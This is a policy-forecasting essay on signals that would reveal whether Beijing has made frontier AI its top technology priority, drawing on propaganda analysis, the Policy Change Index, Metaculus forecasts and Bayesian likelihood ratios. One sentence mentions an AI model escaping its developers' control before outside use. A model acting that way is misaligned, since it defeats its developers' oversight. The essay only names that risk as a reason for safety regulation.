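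American forecasters have also underestimated foreign programs. Many expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and American intelligence missed more than half of Iraq's main nuclear sites. Both programs had people and money but very little publicity. Soviet cybernetics, which Americans overestimated, was widely publicized even though it had very few computers. In all three cases, forecasters would have done better if they had known more about resources and paid less attention to what each government's supporters announced. Putin's 2017 speech about AI is another example of misleading official talk, but the three cases were chosen because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't show how often such talk is misleading.

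### What wartime analysts learned from Nazi broadcasts

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German propaganda to work out what Nazi leaders knew and intended. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) examines how they tried to predict an opponent's next initiative. In a 1959 book, Alexander George, a researcher at RAND, checked the analysts' conclusions against German records that became available after the war. The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, describes 20 case studies.

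Most of the inferences that George could score were accurate, but he could score an inference only if it was definite enough and the right records had survived. The success rate also covers both easy and hard inferences, so it doesn't measure the chance of correctly predicting a major decision.

The most impressive forecast came from British analysts in 1943, when German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain. They reasoned that the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, would not deliberately deceive his own public about something so important to German power, so a new weapon probably existed. They also thought he would not raise hopes too early, because people would lose faith if nothing happened. They assumed he would allow at most three months between the promise and the attack, and used this to estimate when Germany expected to be ready. Germany was indeed developing the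 V-weapons, its flying bombs and rockets.

This reasoning assumed that a broken promise would hurt Goebbels. It would work for some Chinese texts, such as the AI+ plan, which sets adoption targets for particular years, but not for the instruction to "explore" AGI, because no one could show that an official had failed to explore it.

The FCC's analysts did badly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for signs that the Germans were worried about the region, so they kept looking for signs that Germany expected an attack across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Someone who searches Chinese documents only for *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence") could similarly miss a new priority if the leadership described it in terms of computing power or national security.

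The CIA became cautious about propaganda analysis. According to *Propanal*, a US Army thesis (Terrazas 2021), the agency held that a small sample of propaganda could support a "spot inference" but not a prediction of an enemy's intentions. During the Korean War, American soldiers collected enemy leaflets so irregularly that analysts gave up charting their themes. Xi's published statements on AI are also a small sample, and summaries of Politburo meetings add only a few more.

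### A program that reads the People's Daily

In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) used a computer to build a "Policy Change Index" from almost two million articles in the *People's Daily*, the party's official newspaper, far more than a wartime analyst could have read. They assume that the newspaper's editors put the leadership's priorities on the front page. As *The "Value" of Propaganda* explains, the approach also assumes that the party prepares public opinion before it changes policy, so the newspaper's coverage should change first.

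The index for each three-month period takes four steps:

1. Train a model on most of the articles from the previous five years, so that it learns to tell which ones appeared on the front page.
2. Test it on the remaining fifth of the articles from those years.
3. Test it again on the articles from the new quarter.
4. Subtract one score from the other and ignore the sign.

Chan and Zhong use a score called F1, which combines two measures. Suppose the model picks out 100 articles as front-page news and is right about 60, so its precision is 0.6. If the front page actually carried 80 articles, it found 60 of 80, so its recall is 0.75. F1 is then

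2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

If the score fell to 0.50 in the new quarter, the index would be 0.17. Simple accuracy wouldn't work as well, because only about 12 percent of the articles were on the front page, so a model could score 88 percent by predicting that none were.

A sudden fall in F1 means the editors are promoting subjects they used to put on the inside pages. A sudden rise can also signal a change. Around 1990 the front page was hard to predict because reformers and conservatives in the party were still arguing, and it became easier to predict in early 1993 as supporters of market reform began to prevail. The index shows only when a change happened, so Chan and Zhong had to read samples of the articles the model had put on the wrong page to find out what was changing.

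They report that the index rose months before four major changes: the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the start of economic reform in 1978, faster reform in 1993 and slower reform in the mid-2000s. It did not predict the Cultural Revolution in 1966, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the pause in reform that followed, or the stimulus package of 2008. They don't calculate a hit rate, but counting only these seven events gives 57 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 90 percent.

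Even a 57 percent success rate is probably too high. The index didn't exist until 2018, so all four successes are for policy changes that had already happened. The model also learned word meanings from articles printed as late as 2017, which gave it some information about the future, as Chan and Zhong acknowledge. The dates used to match signals with policies are also flexible. The index rose in early 2004, but the policies it is supposed to have predicted didn't come out under their slogan until October 2005. The 1993 signal came before the detailed reforms that November, but a party congress had already adopted the "socialist market economy" as its goal in October 1992.

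In at least one real-time test, in the spring of 2019, the index pointed to China not making large concessions in trade talks with the United States. The talks broke down two weeks later, according to Zhong (2024) in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*. The forecast was good, but it is only one case, and Zhong helped create the index. Chan and Zhong have published the code, so others can check the method, but they have to get the newspaper's text themselves.

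The index's failures matter more for frontier AI than its successes. Mao planned the start of the Cultural Revolution in secret, the 2008 stimulus responded to a sudden shock, and the party didn't want to discuss 1989. A frontier AI program could also be secret, or a quick reaction to an American breakthrough. It wouldn't need much propaganda, because an order to move chips requires the cooperation of a few dozen executives, rather than the millions of people needed to collectivize farms or close state factories. The index could also stay low if AI moved to the front page while everything else stayed where it was. A low index for the *People's Daily* is therefore weak evidence that Xi's priorities haven't changed.

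### Forecasting platforms

The most closely related questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, are about compute. One is whether, if a Chinese company trains a frontier model before 2027, a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. In October 2024, 27 forecasters put the chance at 71 percent, with a range of 50 to 79 percent (Metaculus 2024). The question closes on December 31, 2026, and the answer may depend on which models count as frontier models.

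The other question has more forecasters. In October 2025, 122 Metaculus users expected 64.4 percent of the world's AI computing performance to be in the United States on January 1, 2028, with a range of 53.8 to 77.7 percent. They would probably have chosen a lower number if they had thought a huge Chinese program was likely by then. But the American share could also fall because American companies build data centers in the Gulf, and it could stay high despite a huge Chinese program if that program were short of chips.

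Both forecasts are too old to reflect Xi's July speech or the H200s in Hong Kong. They are also poor proxies for his priorities. China might train a frontier model on its own chips because Washington had cut off the supply of American ones, whatever Xi thought about AGI.

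## Signals that would reveal a change in priorities

No forecasting platform has a question directly about Xi's priorities, so forecasters have to watch for actions the Chinese government would be more likely to take if frontier AI had become its top technology priority. A few of these actions would be nearly conclusive evidence. Others, such as limiting researchers' travel, have already happened and could easily have another cause.

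### How much a signal should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a signal is if priorities have changed than if they have not. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that frontier AI has become China's top technology priority. Beijing then starts admitting foreign AI chips freely. The forecaster judges that Beijing would do this 60 percent of the time if its priorities had changed and 20 percent of the time if they hadn't, so the likelihood ratio is three.

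In 100 such situations, priorities would have changed in 20, and the chips would come in 12 of those. The chips would also come in 16 of the 80 situations where priorities had not changed. The estimate should therefore rise from 20 percent to 12 out of 28, or about 43 percent. The calculation is faster with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 4, and the chips are three times as likely to come if priorities have changed, so the new odds are 3 to 4.

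Now suppose Chinese regulators also drop their complaints about the security of Nvidia's chips. A trade deal with Washington could explain both this and the arrival of the chips without any change in priorities, so the second signal adds less evidence than it would alone. Once the chips have come in, the complaints might disappear 75 percent of the time if priorities have changed and 60 percent of the time if they haven't. The second signal's ratio is then only 1.25, and the estimate rises from 43 to 48 percent. With a ratio of three, like the first signal's, the odds would be 9 to 4, or 69 percent. Several of the real signals from 2026 also share a cause.

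### Kyle Chan's three indicators

Chan proposed three signs that Beijing was racing to AGI: rushing to import foreign chips, centralizing compute and closing its open-weight models. He found none of them when he wrote in February 2026. By December, it had become harder to judge whether China was closing its open-weight models.

One sign of a change in priorities would be Beijing granting permits for most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, even though Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose sales. A trade deal or a production problem at a Chinese chip factory could also lead to permits without a change in priorities. The signal could appear within weeks of a decision, and Nvidia's quarterly sales figures would make it hard to hide. In early December, Beijing was still holding back most of the chips, with some exceptions for training. This indicator won't stay useful for long. If Washington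 stops the sales, or Chinese chips become good enough, Beijing will give up little by refusing Nvidia's chips.

Centralizing compute would mean taking over company data centers, or ordering their owners to reserve them for one laboratory. Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking data centers from Alibaba or Tencent. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has described the government's Nationwide Integrated Compute Network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered computing resources. Such a network lets a company in Shanghai rent idle chips in an inland province, but it is much less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows them down. A forecaster can mostly ignore announcements about connecting data centers and look for chips being moved to one site or put under one manager.

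Few things other than a change in priorities would explain a real takeover, perhaps a war or the rescue of a failing company. A takeover would probably come within a few months of a decision, since China is short of good chips and this is the fastest way to concentrate them. Alibaba and Tencent could hardly hide it from their shareholders and cloud customers. ByteDance is privately held, so an order to ByteDance alone might stay secret for longer. If a visible takeover had a 60 percent chance of following a change in priorities and a 3 percent chance of happening otherwise, seeing one would raise the estimated probability of a change from 20 to 83 percent. There was no public sign of a takeover in early December.

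### Open-weight models

Chan expected that a government racing to AGI would close its models to protect its advantage. This is plausible, but China is behind the United States, so it has less of an advantage to protect. Free models also win users abroad. In DigiChina's forum on the World AI Conference, Kendra Schaefer described their popularity as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

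The government began to consider restrictions soon after Chan wrote. In May 2026 Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had since discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The discussions covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also talked about restricting who could invest in AI startups and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

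Later that month Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against treating that remark as a decision, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the leadership wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten. California uses the same figure for training operations. Chinese regulators are therefore starting to treat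 frontier models as a separate category, and they define it much as an American analyst would.

The draft would not close these models, however. It would ban exports including models trained on what the government calls "core data" and AI agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) also lists technology for generating malicious code among the banned items. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Companies had to start registering some exports immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes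 also reports that Z.ai offered its latest model for download that week. Public comments closed on November 15, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

Beijing has several reasons for these controls that don't depend on a race to AGI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. Officials may also be copying Washington, which in June barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted part of the ban. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official explanation that the revision is routine and not directed at any country. That explanation has some merit. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 12 solar technologies among the additions,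 which Beijing protects because they are valuable and competitors want them. The same motive could account for most of the AI list.

A government order to keep the best models closed would be better evidence, but it might be hard to recognize. Schaefer points out that frontier models are expensive to train and that closed ones earn more money, so companies could stop releasing models openly for commercial reasons. Outsiders also can't see a model that a company keeps to itself. The clearest sign would be several companies with different business models stopping their open releases within a month or two of one another.

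### Travel limits and secrecy

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to private AI companies. Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad since early in the year, and that by September some executives' spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. Officials planned to add more people to the list. New rules that took effect on September 15 give the authorities a legal basis for stopping people from leaving if their conduct might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

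These limits show that Beijing values the researchers, but it would value them even if it saw AI as an ordinary industry. The travel rules also cover chip executives, so they aren't specific to frontier AI. China has good reason to worry about losing its researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved in the opposite direction. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup founded in China, added to officials' fears, and in April 2026 China's economic planner ordered Meta to undo it.

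Travel limits may prompt ambitious young researchers to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Accepting that risk is some evidence that the leadership prioritizes AI. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems about right, which would raise a 20 percent estimate to 27 percent. The draft export controls probably come from the same fear of losing technology, so they add little further evidence. Travel limits can appear early because officials only need to notify a few hundred people, but those people talk, and journalists learned of the 2026 limits within months.

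Scientific silence like the one Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 would be a stronger signal. Today, that would mean leading Chinese laboratories no longer describing their training methods, well-known researchers disappearing from conferences, and companies no longer saying who works for them. Commercial secrecy could produce some of this, as it has at American companies. But a company that lets anyone download its latest model is not keeping its work secret the way a wartime weapons laboratory would.

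### New organizations and promotions

Creating a commission for frontier AI, with its own budget and a head who could overrule ministries, would itself meet the first test of prioritization proposed at the start. This could happen quickly, since Stalin created his Special Committee two weeks after Hiroshima.

The Chinese Communist Party creates commissions to control things as well as to promote them, so a new AI commission's membership and budget would be better evidence of its purpose than its name. In 2014 Xi took charge of a new party group on cybersecurity and the internet, and its office became the country's main internet regulator. If propaganda and police officials dominated an AI commission, it would probably be meant to control AI. If the officials responsible for chips, electricity and the budget ran it, that would suggest the party was racing to develop AI.

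If Beijing created a commission or office with power over frontier AI, it could keep the body's budget and membership secret for a long time. Hiding the body's existence would be harder, because ministries and provinces would need to take instructions from it. Goodrich worked out much of what is known about the Central Science and Technology Commission from provincial notices. But the signal would be easy to miss if that commission's chair, Ding Xuexiang, set up an AI office inside it and funded the office without announcing anything new. In early December, no commission or office with this kind of power over frontier AI was publicly known.

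China's next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, will choose a new Central Committee, which will then name a new Politburo. A Politburo member who had run a large-model laboratory or a national computing program would be a notable change from the rocket engineers and arms executives promoted in 2022. The appointment would be public, but it might not signal a change in priorities, because promotions depend heavily on loyalty and seniority, and the party has been promoting engineers for years without putting AI first.

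An AI scientist's promotion to the Politburo at the 2027 party congress would be a late signal. New Politburo members are usually drawn from provincial leaders, ministers and other senior officials, so a scientist whom Xi noticed in 2026 would have little time to qualify. Appointments to ministries and provinces before the congress will be more useful to watch. An AI specialist who takes over the industry ministry could direct money and chips immediately, whereas a new member of the 205-person Central Committee might have no influence over either.

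### Power supplies and study sessions

The government might also reserve electricity for training, for example by assigning a nuclear plant's output to one data center. The site would be hard to hide because large substations and cooling equipment are visible from space, but it would be difficult to tell whether it was being used to train a new model or to answer questions from millions of customers. China is also building data centers in inland provinces under a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", so a huge new site there could easily have nothing to do with a change in priorities.

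China may not need to reserve power for a large AI cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, or about half of 1 percent of the data-center capacity China had at the end of 2025. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, but even a cluster that needed several times as much power would be easy to supply. Power reservations could become a useful signal if China gets enough chips to build clusters of several million. No such reservation was publicly known in early December.

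A Politburo study session on AI would be weak evidence of a change in priorities if it came on the normal schedule. One of the 27 sessions between October 2022 and July 2026 was specifically about AI, and the Politburo holds about seven a year. At that rate, the chance of another in any given year is roughly one in four, even if priorities haven't changed. The April 2025 session came about three months after DeepSeek's sudden fame, so it could have been prepared in the usual way.

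A session on frontier AI held two weeks after an American breakthrough would be different, because someone would have had to rush it. Even then, the leaders would probably have made their decision before the session. In an emergency, the seven members of the Standing Committee could meet privately and call in any expert they liked, and outsiders might learn of the meeting much later or never. No emergency session on AI was publicly known in early December.

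### Racing, tighter control or fear of accidents

A leadership that recognized the importance of frontier AI could race to build it, tighten its control over the people building it, try to slow the most dangerous work, or do some combination of these. The Soviet bomb project had both huge resources and strict secrecy, so a leadership that tightens control may still be racing.

Changes in the leading laboratories' compute are the best signal of the leadership's priorities. If the leadership is racing to develop AI, those laboratories should get more chips and money. If it mainly wants control, they should need more permissions but get no additional chips. If it seriously fears losing control of AI, officials should be limiting training runs or requiring tests before a company uses a new model internally. Restricting exports or public release would not be enough to address that fear, because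 a model could escape its developers' control before anyone outside the company had used it.

Most of the known measures from 2026 fit the second description. Beijing has restricted travel, foreign investment and exports, and investigated startups that moved abroad. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati found it unclear whether the discussion of restricting models came from concern about how AI systems behave or from fear of losing know-how. She suggested watching whether Xi's July speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter industry regulation.

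The push for AI legislation is similarly ambiguous, because any government might want laws for a product that hundreds of millions of people use. In July Xi called for new AI laws, and Schaefer expected more tests of models' abilities before release. A new law would be slow to arrive but easy to see, since China usually publishes drafts for comment. China had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. When a draft appears, its treatment of the largest models will matter most. Rules about political content would continue existing policy, while a requirement to test for loss of control during training would be a real change, though neither would show that China was racing to develop frontier AI.

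Fears about cybersecurity could lead China to join an AI race even if no one in its leadership believes in AGI. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit flaws in Chinese software, and the founder of a large Chinese security company has said that the country needs its own version. Training a rival to Mythos would take much of the same compute and talent as any other frontier model. If the state paid for one, it would be prioritizing frontier AI for a military reason, as the Soviet government did with computers, and it could do so without any official talk of AGI.

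### Which absences matter

A missing signal is informative only if it would probably have appeared had priorities changed. In the opening example, foreign chips come in 60 percent of the time if priorities have changed and 20 percent of the time if they haven't. If the chips don't come, the estimated probability of a change should fall from 20 to about 11 percent. A signal that appears 6 percent of the time if priorities have changed and 2 percent if they haven't has the same three-to-one ratio, but its absence lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent.

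The most informative missing signal is a move to concentrate compute. A government with too few good chips would find it hard to race for frontier AI without diverting some from other uses, and customers and investors would probably notice. If the chance of a visible diversion is 60 percent after a change in priorities and 3 percent otherwise, not seeing one lowers the estimated probability of a change from 20 percent to about 9 percent. Beijing's reluctance to import chips is the next most informative signal.

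The absence of other signals is much weaker evidence. China has no pressing need to reserve power, the congress hasn't happened yet, and the leadership can discuss AI without holding a study session. The Policy Change Index, which tracks the front page of the *People's Daily*, also might not register a secret program.

Missing signals, like observed ones, can share a cause. A very secret program would hide the commission, its budget and perhaps the early chip transfers, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each absence as independent evidence. A decision made in late November 2026 would also have left little public trace by early December, so the absence of a takeover is better evidence about Beijing's priorities in the summer than about what Xi decided last week.

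The table ranks the signals by how strongly each would suggest that frontier AI had become the top technology priority. The ratios are guesses, and the order is more reliable than the numbers.

| Signal | Ratio if it appears | Easy to hide? | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company compute moved to one training program | 20 | No, except perhaps at ByteDance | No sign |
| AI commission with a budget and power over ministries | 10 | Partly | None known |
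| Foreign chips admitted freely | 3 | No | Mostly held back, with exceptions for training |
| Emergency study session on frontier AI | 3 | The session no, a private meeting yes | None known |
| Government order closing the best models | 2 | Yes, at first | Draft export controls, but open releases continue |
| AI specialists promoted at the 2027 congress | 2 | No | Not yet held |
| Travel limits on researchers | 1.5 | Only briefly | In force and expanding |
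| Power reserved for training | 1.5 | The site no, its purpose yes | None known |
| Comprehensive AI law | About 1 | No | Called for, not passed |
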